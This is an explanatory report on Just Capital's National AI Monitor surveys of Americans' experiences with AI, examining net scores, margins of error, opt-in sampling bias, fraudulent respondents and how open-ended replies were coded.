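# Just Capital's October 2026 finding that Americans' experiences with AI are net positive

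## What the survey asked and what it found

The nonprofit Just Capital commissions the *National AI Monitor*, a monthly survey of how adults in the United States think artificial intelligence (AI) is affecting them. For the second edition, published in October 2026, the polling firm Harris Poll surveyed 1,010 adults online. The overall net score was +37, meaning the share of people who reported a positive effect was 37 percentage points larger than the share who reported a negative one. The first edition's score was +35, so Just Capital announced that Americans had remained "net positive" about AI for a second month.

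A net positive result means that positive answers outnumber negative ones, which can happen even when most people are not positive. The finding covers how people think AI has affected them so far, not what they want governments or companies to do about it. Americans sound much warier when pollsters ask about that. In Just Capital's *AI Safety Outranks Competitiveness as Top Concern* (2026), for instance, the public put safety and security ahead of US competitiveness, and other polling by the same organization found wide support for slowing AI development.

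Just Capital names each edition of the survey after a month, but people don't always answer in that month. Harris ran the August edition on August 13–17, the September edition from September 30 to October 2, and the October edition on October 19–21. The September edition, which this report covers, therefore consists largely of answers people gave in October. Just Capital published it in mid-October; its chief executive, Martin Whittaker, called this second wave new in a newsletter from the week large US companies began reporting third-quarter profits.

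### Who runs the Monitor, and why

The hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones II founded Just Capital in 2014 with the author Deepak Chopra, the media entrepreneur Arianna Huffington and others. It polls Americans about how companies should behave, then ranks about a thousand of the largest US companies by how well they match the answers. It also sells data to companies. In February 2026 Just Capital (2026) announced an upgraded version of its main product, Just Intelligence, with five Fortune 500 firms as early users of the paid version. It said it was moving from "external evaluator to a performance partner".

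Just Capital is open about wanting to influence what companies do. In a 2015 release, *Major National Poll Defines What It Means To Be A JUST Company*, Jones explained the founding idea that corporate behavior will change once companies understand what their employees, customers and investors want. On its *About Us* page, Just Capital now says it turns public expectations into "decision-grade intelligence" for business leaders. In its *FAQ*, it promises that it takes no money from companies in return for ranking them or to fund its independent research. According to its *Mission & Impact* page, fifteen companies supported it in other ways in 2023, as program partners or corporate sponsors, and the chairman of its board, Dan Schulman, is also chief executive of Verizon.

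None of this suggests the numbers are wrong. Harris collected the answers, and Just Capital publishes results that AI companies would rather not see, including a negative score for the environment in every edition of the Monitor. But an organization that advises executives has a reason to present public opinion as something they can win over. When Whittaker introduced the first edition, he told leaders who want Americans to see a place for themselves in an AI economy that "this is your roadmap". It therefore helps to read the scores separately from the commentary.

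Just Capital launched the Monitor on September 16, 2026, with the August results, saying that existing research "primarily measures public sentiment about AI in the abstract". A person who has never used a chatbot can still have a firm opinion on whether AI will be good for the country, and that opinion may come entirely from the news. Asking whether AI has affected respondents' own jobs or dealings with companies comes closer to measuring experience. The gap in research was perhaps smaller than the launch release suggested, since other pollsters also ask about daily life. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on the day Harris began work on the September edition, included a question on whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. That question is about expectations, however, while the Monitor's main question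 is about effects to date.

### The seven questions

Respondents first rate AI's overall effect on them so far, then its effect in five areas: at work, as a customer, in their community, as an investor, and on the environment. Finally, they say how optimistic they are about where AI is headed and how it may affect them over the next few years.

Every question has the same five-point scale, from "very negative" to "very positive", and respondents can also choose "I don't know". Without that option, people who can't tell whether AI has affected their savings would probably pick the middle of the scale, which would mix them with people who see no effect. After every question except the last, respondents answer an open-ended question, explaining their rating in their own words. Just Capital sorts these replies into categories to learn why respondents gave the ratings they did.

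The five areas are the groups of stakeholders (workers, customers, communities, the environment and shareholders) that Just Capital has long used to judge companies, and were not designed with AI in mind. They suit an organization that wants to tell companies where their use of AI is going well or badly. But the survey has no separate question about AI in schools or hospitals, children who talk to chatbots, or AI in the news people read. Respondents' views on these topics can affect only the overall rating and the outlook for the next few years.

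The five areas also differ in how directly people experience them. Someone who drafts reports with an AI tool knows firsthand whether it saves time. Very few people can observe AI's effect on the environment, except perhaps those who live near a data center. Whittaker's summary of the August answers gave the shares of Americans who said AI was having a positive or negative impact "on the environment", not on them. So the contrast with polls about AI "in the abstract" holds well for work but rather poorly for the environment, where most people must be answering from what they have read or heard.

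### How the net score works

Just Capital boils each question down to one number. It adds the "somewhat positive" and "very positive" answers together, does the same for the two negative answers, and subtracts:

net score = % positive − % negative

The result can range from −100, if everyone is negative, to +100, if everyone is positive. In the August edition, 56% reported a positive overall effect and 21% a negative one, for a result of +35 (56 − 21). Just Capital also released the August percentages for work and the environment.

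| August edition | Positive | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall effect to date | 56% | 21% | +35 |
| Work | 57% | 9% | +48 |
| Environment | 23% | 40% | −17 |

The percentages explain why AI's effect on people at work scored 13 points higher than its overall effect in the first two rows. The positive shares were almost identical. Nearly all of the difference came from negative answers, which fell from 21% for AI's overall effect to 9% for its effect on people at work.

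Identical scores can also come from quite different publics. In August, investments and customer experience both came out at +21. For investments, 42% of respondents reported no effect at all, which leaves at most 58% who took a side, and a score of +21 then means that no more than about 40% were positive and 19% negative. Just Capital called the customer results "mixed". A split of, say, 50% positive and 29% negative would give the same +21 with far more people on both sides. The investment result would describe a public that has mostly not noticed anything, while the customer result would describe one that has noticed and disagrees. (The 50–29 split is only an illustration.)

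The September headline score of +37 could mean that anywhere from 37% to about 68% of respondents answered positively, depending on how many chose the middle of the scale. Given the August split, a small majority probably did, but the score alone does not establish that. The score also counts "somewhat positive" and "very positive" answers equally, so it would not change if people moved from one to the other.

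Just Capital also excludes "I don't know" answers from the calculation, so the percentages presumably cover only the people who gave a rating. Suppose that out of 100 people, 40 report a positive effect, 10 a negative one and 20 no effect, while 30 don't know. The score is +30 if all 100 are counted, but +43 (57% − 14%) if only the 70 who gave a rating are counted.

The August figure for work suggests that the percentages leave out some respondents. Whittaker reported that 57% of Americans felt a positive effect at work, but only about six in ten American adults have a job. For 57% of all adults to have felt that effect, almost every worker would have to be pleased with AI, or many retired people would have to have reported an effect at work. It is much more plausible that many people without jobs answered "I don't know" and were excluded, or that Harris asked only workers. Either way, "57%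 of those who gave a rating" would be a safer description. The community score may have the same problem, because Just Capital noted in August that many respondents were not sure how AI was affecting their communities, which would shrink the group behind the score.

### The September scores

Just Capital (2026) listed the September scores next to those of the other two editions when it released the third edition on November 18.

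| Question | Net score, September edition |
|---|---|
| Overall effect to date | +37 |
| Work | +44 |
| Customer experience | +25 |
| Investments | +24 |
| Community | +12 |
| Environment | −12 |
| Over the next few years | +12 |

Work had the highest score, and Just Capital named productivity at work as a main reason for the positive overall result. Only the environment had a negative score. None of the changes since August was statistically significant, so the September edition is best read as a second measurement of roughly the same opinions.

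The overall score comes from a separate question, and it is twice the mean of the five area scores, which is about +19. People who sum up AI's effect on them may think mainly of their work and give little thought to power plants or local traffic. Or they may be thinking of uses that none of the five areas covers, such as asking a chatbot to explain a medical letter or plan a trip. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that the overall score reflects little of how people see AI's effect on their communities or the environment, where public argument about AI is often fiercest.

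The score falls from +37 for AI's effect so far to +12 for its expected effect over the next few years. This 25-point drop is larger than the 20-point drop in August. Just Capital wrote in its release that optimism "wanes markedly" compared with sentiment today.

Part of the 25-point drop may reflect a change of subject, from the respondent's own life to AI in general, and not only the move from present to future. The overall question is about the respondent, while the final one covers both where AI is headed and how it may affect the respondent. A bookkeeper who likes her new software and expects to keep liking it, but fears what AI will do to the country, has no obvious answer to the final question. Just Capital also has less evidence about the causes of the drop than its release implies. It wrote that worries about the environment, the trustworthiness of AI models and jobs weigh on people's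 outlook. That may well be right, but the final question is the only one without a "why" after it, so the explanation has to come from what people wrote about other questions.

Whittaker sees the results as good news that others have overlooked. In the September release he argued against "an assumption that Americans are against AI", said that respondents were telling "a more hopeful story", and called their optimism "one of the most underappreciated signals in the AI conversation today". The scores support only part of this interpretation. More people do report good effects than bad ones, but "optimism" is harder to defend, since the one question about optimism scored +12, level with community and above only the environment. The scores also don't show whether Americans are "against AI", because the Monitor has no question about whether companies should build it faster, more slowly or not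 at all. People can like what a technology does for them and still want tighter control of it.

His later statements are more guarded. In the November release he saw the first hints of a split between people's contentment with what AI does for them and their fear of what it will do to society. The day before that release, Whittaker (2026), in *Americans worry capitalism won't work for them in the AI era*, reported that only half of Americans believe capitalism as it now works gives people like them a fair chance to prosper. Both remarks fit the scores better than the idea that Americans' optimism is underappreciated.

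### Where the respondents come from

Harris surveyed 1,010 people, and the Monitor's results apply to Americans in general only if those people resemble the rest of the country. That depends largely on how the pollster found them. Pollsters recruit a probability panel at random, often by drawing home addresses from a near-complete list, so almost every adult has a known chance of being invited. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take online surveys, usually for small rewards. Opt-in panels are cheaper and faster, which makes a monthly survey easier to afford, but nobody knows what chance any given adult had of being in one.

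Just Capital has used both probability-based and opt-in samples. Its FAQ describes the surveys behind its company rankings as probability-based, and for the 2019 survey of 4,000 people it worked with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. For a September 2026 poll on AI safety and China, it used Harris's survey tool, which drew 2,000 people from opt-in panels. The Monitor's releases do not name the source of the sample, but they give a "credible interval", a model-based range of uncertainty, which was plus or minus 3.6 points for the September edition. Pollsters mostly report such intervals for samples they did not draw at random, so the Monitor's sample was probably opt-in.

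Just Capital's *Americans' Views on Business 2026* (2026) used Harris to survey 1,007 respondents, while the previous year's survey used another firm and 2,004 respondents. Because the pollster changed, Just Capital declined to compare the two years on some questions. The Monitor has used Harris from the start, so its editions are comparable with one another, but comparing a Monitor score with a percentage from a different pollster's panel takes more care.

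Pollsters have two standard ways to make an opt-in sample look more like the population. They can set quotas and stop accepting, for example, women over 65 once they have enough. They can also weight the answers, counting some respondents more than others. If college graduates make up half of a sample but only 40% of adults, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. Suppose graduates in this sample have a net score of +50 and the others +30. Weighting then lowers the overall net score from +40 to +38.

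Weighting can correct only for traits that the pollster knows about and chooses to use. People who join online survey panels may be more at ease with computers than others of the same age and education, and if that also makes them happier with AI, a score can come out too high even after careful weighting. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), from a separate project with a similar name, the National AI Opinion Monitor, addresses part of this problem. It also used a nonrandom sample, but its researchers set quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, then reweighted the 5,154 respondents on a longer list of traits that included internet use. Just Capital shares the weighting variables for its own Monitor only on request.

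## How firm the numbers are

Just Capital had published three editions of the Monitor by the end of November 2026. Harris asked about a thousand adults the same seven questions for each edition.

| | August | September | October | Change, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field dates | August 13–17 | September 30–October 2 | October 19–21 | |
| Adults surveyed | 1,008 | 1,010 | 1,008 | |
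| Overall effect to date | +35 | +37 | +42 | +7 |
| Work | +48 | +44 | +47 | −1 |
| Customer experience | +21 | +25 | +26 | +5 |
| Community | +7 | +12 | +15 | +8 |
| Investments | +21 | +24 | +31 | +10 |
| Environment | −17 | −12 | −9 | +8 |
| Over the next few years | +15 | +12 | +14 | −1 |

The gaps between editions are uneven. Harris started the September edition 44 days after finishing the August one, and the October edition 17 days after the September one. The overall score rose 2 points over the longer gap and 5 over the shorter one, a difference in pace that a chart with evenly spaced points would hide. All three editions came before the midterm elections of November 3. Whittaker noted in his newsletter that the Nasdaq fell 4% after the vote as investors sold technology shares, so some people who were pleased with their retirement accounts in October may have felt differently a few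 weeks later.

When Just Capital released the October scores, it described Americans' experiences with AI as "trending positive or remaining steady across every measure" since August. Whether that is right depends on how much the scores would move by chance if nobody's opinion had changed.

### What "plus or minus 3.6 points" covers

Harris gives a credible interval of ±3.5 points for the August edition and ±3.6 for the other two. To get a credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics, an analyst combines a model with the data. The resulting range contains the true value with 95% probability, provided the model is right. Pollsters who draw people at random can instead calculate the familiar margin of error, which is based on how far samples of a given size tend to stray from the population. Harris used an opt-in sample, so its model in effect assumes that the weighted respondents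 were picked at random from all adults.

Just Capital does not report an interval for all its online polls. For its September poll on AI safety and China, which used opt-in panels, it wrote that "no estimate of theoretical sampling error can be calculated". It gave the same warning about an August 18 survey of 1,000 adults on slowing AI development. If the Monitor's sample is also opt-in, as seems likely, Just Capital is inconsistent about when it reports an interval for this kind of sample. The interval is still a useful guide to how much the results would vary if Harris repeated the survey in the same way, but it can't show whether the people on the panel differ from everyone else.

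The size of the interval also gives a hint about the weighting. For a percentage p from a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error is largest when 50% of respondents give a particular answer. For 1,008 people, that maximum is ±3.1 points. Harris's ±3.5 or ±3.6 is 13 to 17% wider, presumably to allow for weighting, which makes results less precise because some people's answers count for more than others'. A survey of about 780 equally weighted people would have a margin of ±3.5 points.

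That loss is fairly ordinary. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults about AI and reported a margin of ±3.48 points. It also published a design effect of 1.67, the factor by which weighting and other features of the sample increase the variance. Its 1,320 respondents therefore gave about as much precision as 790 equally weighted ones. The Monitor's equivalent factor can only be inferred from the interval, and is roughly 1.3 or 1.4.

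Even this calculation rests on an assumption about Harris's method. For a separate survey of 1,007 people aged 18 to 25, Just Capital reported an interval of ±3.1 points, which is what the simple formula gives without allowing for weighting. That sample may have needed very little weighting, or Harris may have calculated the interval differently.

### The error of a net score

The ±3.6-point margin of error applies to a single percentage, such as the share of people who reported a positive effect. A net score, which is the difference between two percentages from the same sample, has a larger margin of error. If one respondent out of 100 switches from negative to positive, the positive share rises by one point but the net score rises by two.

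To calculate the error, count each positive answer as +1, each negative answer as −1 and each answer in the middle as 0. The net score, written as a fraction, is the average of these numbers. Let p be the share of positive answers and q the share of negative ones. The average is then p − q. Squaring the numbers turns every +1 and −1 into 1, so the average of the squares is p + q. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

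variance = p + q − (p − q)²

The standard error, which measures the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value, is the square root of the variance divided by the number of people:

standard error = √[(p + q − (p − q)²)/n]

Among 1,008 respondents in August, 56% of answers about AI's overall effect were positive and 21% were negative, for a net score of +35. The standard error is about 2.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of error of ±5.0 points before accounting for weighting. If weighting widens this margin by the same proportion as it seems to widen Harris's own interval, the margin is about ±5.6 points, and the 95% interval runs from about +29 to +41.

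If its answers split in a similar way, the September edition has a nearly identical margin, so its headline score of +37 could be anywhere from about +31 to +43. A score that far above zero is very unlikely to be due to chance. The scores closer to zero are also unlikely to be due to chance. If nearly everyone gave a rating, the margin on the +12 for the next few years would be about ±7 even in the worst case, where nobody chose the middle of the scale.

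The margin of error differs between questions because the answers split differently. In August, 57% rated their experiences with AI at work as positive and 9% as negative. The margin would be about ±4.6 points if all 1,008 people had given a rating, or about ±5.9 if only 600 had, perhaps because many respondents have no job. These margins are estimates because Just Capital does not publish how many people each score is based on.

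### Which changes stand out from chance

Comparing two editions brings in the error of both. For independent samples, the margins combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(5.6² + 5.7²) ≈ 8 points

The overall scores of two editions therefore need to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 2-point rise from August to September and the 4-point fall at work between the same editions are both well below that, so the fall is weak evidence of a backlash in offices.

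Just Capital's statements fit this calculation. It reported no significant change between consecutive editions. The largest was the 7-point rise for investments between September and October, just short of the roughly 7.3 points needed for significance on that score. Fewer people take a side on investments, so its margin is a little smaller. Between August and October, Just Capital found significant changes only for community (8 points), investments (10) and the environment (8). The overall score moved by 7 points, which was not significant.

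But the environment score's published change is barely above the threshold. Based on the August percentages and a plausible split for October, the score needed to move by about 7.8 points. It moved by 8, and rounding could easily hide a difference that small. The Annenberg Public Policy Center says it adds unrounded percentages and rounds the total once. Just Capital doesn't describe its rounding. If it subtracts one rounded percentage from another, each score can be off by as much as a point, and a published change of 8 could really be anywhere from 6 to 10.

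Testing seven scores at once makes the 8-point changes even weaker evidence. A test at the usual 5% level has a 1 in 20 chance of flagging a score that has not really changed. With seven independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which would raise the threshold for significance to about 11 points for most of the Monitor's scores and about 10 for investments. The changes for community and the environment would then fall below the threshold, and the change for investments would almost exactly equal it. Just Capital probably made no such correction, since it counted 8-point changes as significant.

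Three false alarms out of seven would still be rare. If the tests were independent, it would happen about four times in a thousand. The true chance is higher because the same people answer all seven questions, so a sample with a few more AI enthusiasts would raise several scores together. Even so, some improvement between August and October seems likely, and the evidence is strongest for investments. "Remaining steady" fairly describes the scores for work and the next few years, which each fell by a point. The gains for community and the environment are too uncertain to rely on much until they appear again in another edition or two.

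The gap between the overall score and the score for the next few years is well beyond chance in every edition. It also seems to have grown, from 20 points in August to 25 in September and 28 in October. If that growth is real, it would matter a great deal for the question of how people can like AI and still fear it. But the growth is less certain than the gap, because it involves four scores, each with its own error. The combined error depends on the correlation between people's answers to the two questions, which Just Capital has not published. If the correlation were 0.5, the gap would have to grow by more than 8 points to be distinguishable from chance, and it has grown by 8.

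A larger sample would make smaller changes detectable. For its AI report the year before, Just Capital (2025) worked with Harris to survey more than 2,000 adults. With a sample that size, the change in the overall score needed for statistical significance would fall from about 8 points to less than 6, and the rise from August to October would have been significant.

Asking the same people again would help even more, because much of the luck in who ended up in the sample would cancel out. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this in its summer survey, where 1,241 of the 1,320 adults had also taken part in the previous wave. If the same people answered two editions of the Monitor and their answers had a correlation of 0.6, an invented but reasonable figure, a change of about 5 points would be enough. Just Capital doesn't mention any overlap between its samples, and the calculations above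 assume there is none.

### Leaving out "I don't know"

In the earlier example, where 30 of 100 people were unsure, leaving them out raised the net score from +30 to +43. The score among all respondents equals the score among those who gave a rating, multiplied by the share who gave one. Leaving out the unsure therefore moves a score further from zero but never changes its sign. If 10% of respondents were unsure about AI's overall effect in September, the published +37 would be about +33 among everyone. If 20% were unsure, it would be about +30. With 20% unsure about the environment, that score would be about −10 instead of −12.

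Just Capital never states outright whether people who answered "I don't know" count toward the total it uses to calculate its net score. In every release, it states that these answers are "excluded from the calculation rather than counted as neutral". That wording makes sense only if Just Capital removes them from the total, because leaving them in would affect the score exactly as counting them as neutral would. It also doesn't say whether the separate percentages it has released, such as the 56% and 21% for August, use the same total. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, by comparison, states that its percentages are shares of everyone who was asked the question.

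Whether the percentages include unsure respondents matters most where there are many of them, as there were on the question about communities and probably on the one about investments. In August, Just Capital wrote that most Americans were not aware of any effect on their investments or savings, although only 42% had reported no effect. For "most" to be correct, at least another 8% must have answered "I don't know". If the 42% already excludes unsure people, they must make up at least about 14% of all respondents, and the August investment score of +21 would be no higher than +18 with them included.

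A score can also change from one edition to the next because the number of unsure people changes. Suppose 10 of the 30 unsure people in the example decide AI has had no effect on them. The base grows from 70 to 80, and the net score falls from +43 to +37.5, although nobody feels worse about AI. Publishing the share of "I don't know" answers alongside each score would let readers rule this out.

### People an online panel may miss

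All of these margins describe chance error, which shrinks as the sample grows, but not bias, which pushes results in the same direction every time and does not shrink. If Harris's panel contains too many people who enjoy new technology, even a survey of 100,000 of its members would give a precise but wrong result. Similar scores across three editions show that the method gives stable results, but all three could share the same bias. Comparing editions largely cancels out a constant bias, so the Monitor may measure changes better than levels.

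The survey most obviously misses adults who don't use the internet, a small group, many of them old. It also misses a larger group who go online but would never sign up to answer questionnaires for small rewards, because they are too busy, distrust companies that collect personal data, or don't read English well enough. Distrust of data collection is a particular problem here, since people who refuse to join a survey panel for that reason may well dislike AI for the same reason.

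Weighting can only partly correct for differences between people who take online surveys and people who don't. A 70-year-old woman who regularly fills in online surveys may also use a chatbot, while her neighbor does neither. Giving the first woman's answers more weight doesn't add her neighbor's opinions. Weighting by internet use, as Rutgers did, helps correct for how often people go online, but probably helps less with how they feel about what they find there.

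Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau of the Pew Research Center measured how large such errors can be in *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023). They asked three opt-in samples and three probability panels the same questions, then compared the weighted results with 28 benchmarks from high-quality sources such as large government surveys. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, and the probability panels by 2.6. Among adults under 30 and among Hispanic adults, the opt-in samples were off by about 11 points on average.

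The benchmarks were mostly facts about people's lives, because no official record of opinions about AI exists. The figures therefore don't apply directly to the Monitor, but they give a rough idea of how large its errors could be. If the positive share in September were 6 points too high and the negative share 6 points too low, the true net score would be +25 instead of +37. That error is much larger than the credible interval suggests, but the result would still be net positive.

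How much bias would it take to wipe out the result altogether? Suppose the Monitor correctly represents some adults, who have a net score of +37, and misses a share m of the population with a net score of −60. (That could mean 10% positive and 70% negative, a very unhappy group.) The true score for everyone is zero when

37 × (1 − m) − 60 × m = 0

which gives m = 37/97, or about 38%. The table repeats the calculation for other groups.

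| Net score of the missing adults | Share of the population needed to lower +37 to +25 | Share needed to lower +37 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 100% |
| −20 | 21% | 65% |
| −60 | 12% | 38% |
| −100 | 9% | 27% |

The survey is much stronger evidence that the overall score is positive than of how positive it is. For the true score to be zero, Harris would have to be missing more than a third of the country, and that third would have to be overwhelmingly hostile to AI, which is hard to believe. But the true score would be only +25 if Harris were missing an eighth of the population and that eighth had a score of −60.

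The score of +12 for the next few years is less firm. It would fall to zero if a group missing from the survey scored −60 and made up only 17% of adults. The environment's score would probably stay negative, because people who avoid online panels are unlikely to like data centers more than people who join the panels do.

### Careless and fraudulent answers

Some panel members don't answer in good faith. They may rush through surveys to collect the reward, open several accounts, or live in another country. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* (2020), Courtney Kennedy and colleagues at Pew examined more than 60,000 interviews and judged 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in and crowdsourced polls to be bogus, compared with about 1% in panels recruited through home addresses.

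Kennedy and colleagues found that these people tended to choose positive answers whatever the question, which pushes net scores up. Random answers would mostly pull scores toward zero instead. If 5% of the Monitor's respondents gave positive answers to everything, the other 95% would need a net score of only about +34 to produce the published +37. This effect is modest and can't explain why the environment came out negative in all three editions, but it could make every score a little too high.

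AI has since made convincing fake respondents much cheaper. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that took surveys by itself while keeping up a consistent personality and background. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch careless people and bots. Westwood didn't measure how many such programs are at work on commercial panels, and nobody outside the panel companies is well placed to count them.

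Real people also use language models to answer surveys. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero's *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025) reports that 34% of participants on a popular research platform said they had used them to answer open-ended questions. It also found that text from language models was more uniform and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT existed. Six of the Monitor's seven questions are followed by a request for an explanation, which is a fair amount of typing for a small reward. Respondents who use a chatbot to write their explanations may still rate AI honestly, but those explanations would be weaker evidence of what they think.

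Harris may well have good defenses against all this, but Just Capital's releases don't describe them or report how many responses Harris threw out.

### What Just Capital has not published

Just Capital discloses subgroup sizes and weighting variables only on request. It is more open about some of its other surveys. In its summer report on AI, Just Capital (2026) linked to a full methodology for a poll of 1,000 adults, 102 institutional investors and 105 corporate executives. For the poll on AI safety and China, it listed the quotas (gender, age, region, income and race) and the traits used in weighting, which included education and party identification. A similar paragraph in each Monitor release would answer several of the questions raised here. Information on party identification would be especially useful, because a sample with too many supporters of one party could skew the scores on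 a subject that has become political.

The missing subgroup sizes matter because Just Capital draws conclusions about small groups. In October, for example, it reported that adults aged 65 and over had a net negative outlook for the next few years. They make up more than a fifth of US adults, so a sample of 1,008 would contain around 220 of them if it matched the population. If four in five of those gave a positive or negative answer, the margin on their net score would be about ±14 points. Just Capital's release doesn't give the score, but a score of −5 or −10 would be too close to zero to show that older Americans are pessimistic on balance.

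Just Capital got a more precise measure of young people's views by surveying 1,007 people aged 18 to 25 separately. The margin of error for a single percentage was ±3.1 points. An ordinary edition of the Monitor would include perhaps 130 people of that age, with a margin of about ±10 points.

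## The reasons people gave, and who was more positive

A pollster has to sort a thousand typed replies to turn them into a finding. Usually a researcher reads a few hundred, lists categories with a rule for each, and then assigns every reply to one or more of them. On careful projects, a second person independently sorts some of the same replies to check whether the rules are clear enough for two people to apply them the same way. Many firms now use a language model for some or all of this work.

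The result is a coded share, the percentage of replies that fall into a category. It shows how common a reason was, as long as the reader knows which replies were included in the total. A quotation shows only that one respondent wrote it and that someone thought it worth printing. Just Capital printed seven quotations with the September edition, all from people who had chosen "very positive" or "very negative". That leaves out people who felt only somewhat positive or negative, whose reasons may well be duller and more mixed.

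Just Capital doesn't explain in its releases whether people or software sorted the replies, or whether one reply could count under two headings. For example, a 19-year-old woman whose reply appears under "job loss" wrote that AI was taking people's jobs and reusing people's faces and videos without their consent. If each reply counts under only one heading, her complaint about consent isn't counted.

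### Reasons for liking AI at work

In a newsletter about the August edition, Just Capital's Whittaker reported that 27% of positive replies mentioned gains in productivity or quality, 19% efficiency or time savings, and 8% the automation of routine tasks. These figures presumably describe replies to the work question, since he listed them directly after the results for work, but he didn't say so.

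The three categories overlap. A payroll clerk who writes that AI checks her timesheets, so she finishes earlier and makes fewer mistakes, would be giving all three reasons. The combined total is therefore more reliable than the figure for each category. If each reply was counted in only one category, 54% of the positive replies were about getting work done faster, better or with less drudgery, and the other 46% gave reasons Whittaker didn't list, or perhaps no real reason.

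For September, Just Capital called productivity at work "a primary driver" of positive experiences, but it supported this with only two quotations and did not report what share of responses mentioned productivity. A 59-year-old man wrote that AI handles the structured, logical work and leaves him time for human expertise. A 39-year-old man wrote, "I can do 10x the work I used to do", and said he felt more confident in areas where he had little experience.

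By October the heading had become "the ability to focus on more fulfilling work". Under it, Just Capital quoted a self-employed 58-year-old man in Florida whose AI tools handle administrative tasks so that he can concentrate on strategy. The 59-year-old had written something very similar a few weeks earlier under "productivity", so the new heading is poor evidence that people's reasons had changed. Just Capital refers readers to the Monitor for further findings from the open-ended questions.

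### Customers, communities and investors

Just Capital said that speed, convenience and personalization attracted customers to AI. A 42-year-old woman who reported a very positive experience praised faster support and better recommendations but was concerned about privacy. In October, a 37-year-old woman in Texas who was also very positive gave similar reasons, and Just Capital included her concerns about data privacy, inaccurate information and less contact with people. Her concern about human contact fits the August edition, where Just Capital called the human touch "a top priority" for customers. The net score counts both women simply as positive, although both worry about whether companies will protect their privacy.

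The two replies are oddly similar. Both list convenience, recommendations and quicker support before turning to privacy. Two people may have independently given similar answers to the same question, but chatbots also tend to write this way. In the study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, about a third of participants on one survey platform said they had used a language model to answer open-ended questions.

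There is less evidence about communities. Many respondents in August weren't sure whether AI had affected theirs, and Just Capital printed no reply about communities in September. In October it printed one, from a 33-year-old man in California who credited AI with managing local traffic and cutting gridlock. He may well have noticed shorter drives, but few drivers could tell whether software, a new lane or fewer commuters had caused them. Whittaker's summary of the August answers mentioned people's anxiety about protecting jobs in their communities, which suggests that some of the answers about communities were partly about work.

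Investors can gain from AI without using it. "My 401k is doing pretty well and AI is driving the market," wrote a 34-year-old man with a lower income, referring to the retirement account that many US employers offer. His claim about the market was reasonable. Whittaker's newsletter, which repeated the quotation, noted that Goldman Sachs expected ten companies, led by AI firms, to account for more than two-thirds of that quarter's earnings growth in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

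This benefit reaches only people who own shares, directly or through a fund. Whittaker cited Gallup's finding that 59% of Americans have an active 401(k), but only 28% of workers who earn less than $50,000 do. That probably explains why many of the 42% who in August reported no effect on them as investors did so. Others may own a fund invested heavily in AI companies without knowing it. The investment score therefore depends as much on who holds shares and how the market has done lately as on the technology.

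### Reasons for disliking it

Just Capital grouped the negative replies in September under environmental impacts, distrust and job loss. It gave no percentages, so a reader can't tell which of the three was most common.

The environmental complaints were about data centers, water, electricity and strain on the power grid. A 50-year-old man objected to the drain on "communities too poor to fight back", which is as much a complaint about fairness as about the environment. A retired 73-year-old woman in Texas was very negative about AI and the environment. She wrote in October that she saw value in AI but questioned whether so many applications needed it, given the land and water that data centers take up. Neither described any harm to themselves.

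The quotation under "distrust" came from a 65-year-old woman: "I do not trust AI or the makers." She didn't think anyone could control it. She was explaining her rating of AI's overall effect on her so far, but her reply is about what AI might do, not anything it had done to her. The Monitor is meant to measure experience rather than abstract opinion, but at least one respondent evidently answered with an abstract opinion. The same must happen with positive ratings, where someone excited by news about AI could report a good effect that is little more than excitement.

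The 19-year-old wrote about job loss affecting other people, but a 32-year-old woman in Ohio, whom Just Capital quoted in October, wrote, "I lost my job to AI". Cases like hers seem uncommon so far. Just Capital's newsletter, *The Just Report*, cited Gallup's finding that only 1% of laid-off workers name AI as the main reason. Yet in Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of people aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI.

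Axios pointed out that the true share of losses is probably smaller, but the poll and the Gallup figure conflict less than they seem to, because many people can know about the same lost job. Suppose one young adult in 200 had lost a job to AI and everyone knew 60 others. The chance of knowing at least one person who had lost a job would be

1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 26%

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a quarter of young adults would know about a rare event involving AI. People who have lost nothing themselves can then reasonably report good experiences with AI and still be pessimistic about its future.

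### Does productivity explain the score?

People who mention productivity may have rated AI positively for other reasons. Respondents choose a rating first and explain it afterwards, so someone who enjoys using chatbots, or admires the companies that make them, may instead say that AI saves time, which is an easy answer and sounds more serious.

Some people also write more than others. A consultant might describe finishing a report in an hour, which can be classified as productivity, while a warehouse worker might type only "it's ok", which gives no reason to classify. If desk workers write fuller replies, productivity will look like a more common reason than it is. Just Capital hasn't said in its releases whether blank or vague replies count in the total.

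The reasons satisfied people gave don't show whether others had the same experience and felt differently about it. A poll of workers in the *Just Report* newsletter shows that people's experiences and their feelings about them can be only loosely connected. In the poll, 34% said their workload had grown since their company began using AI, mostly because they had to check and correct its output. But among workers who said AI had changed their job, 88% called the change positive. If everyone with a heavier workload also said AI had changed their job, at most 12% of all workers could have had a heavier workload and not called the change positive. That leaves at least 22% of all workers, or nearly two-thirds of those with a heavier workload, who did call it positive. Just Capital took this as a sign that workers find the trade-off worthwhile. These workers may have become more productive even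 though their workload grew.

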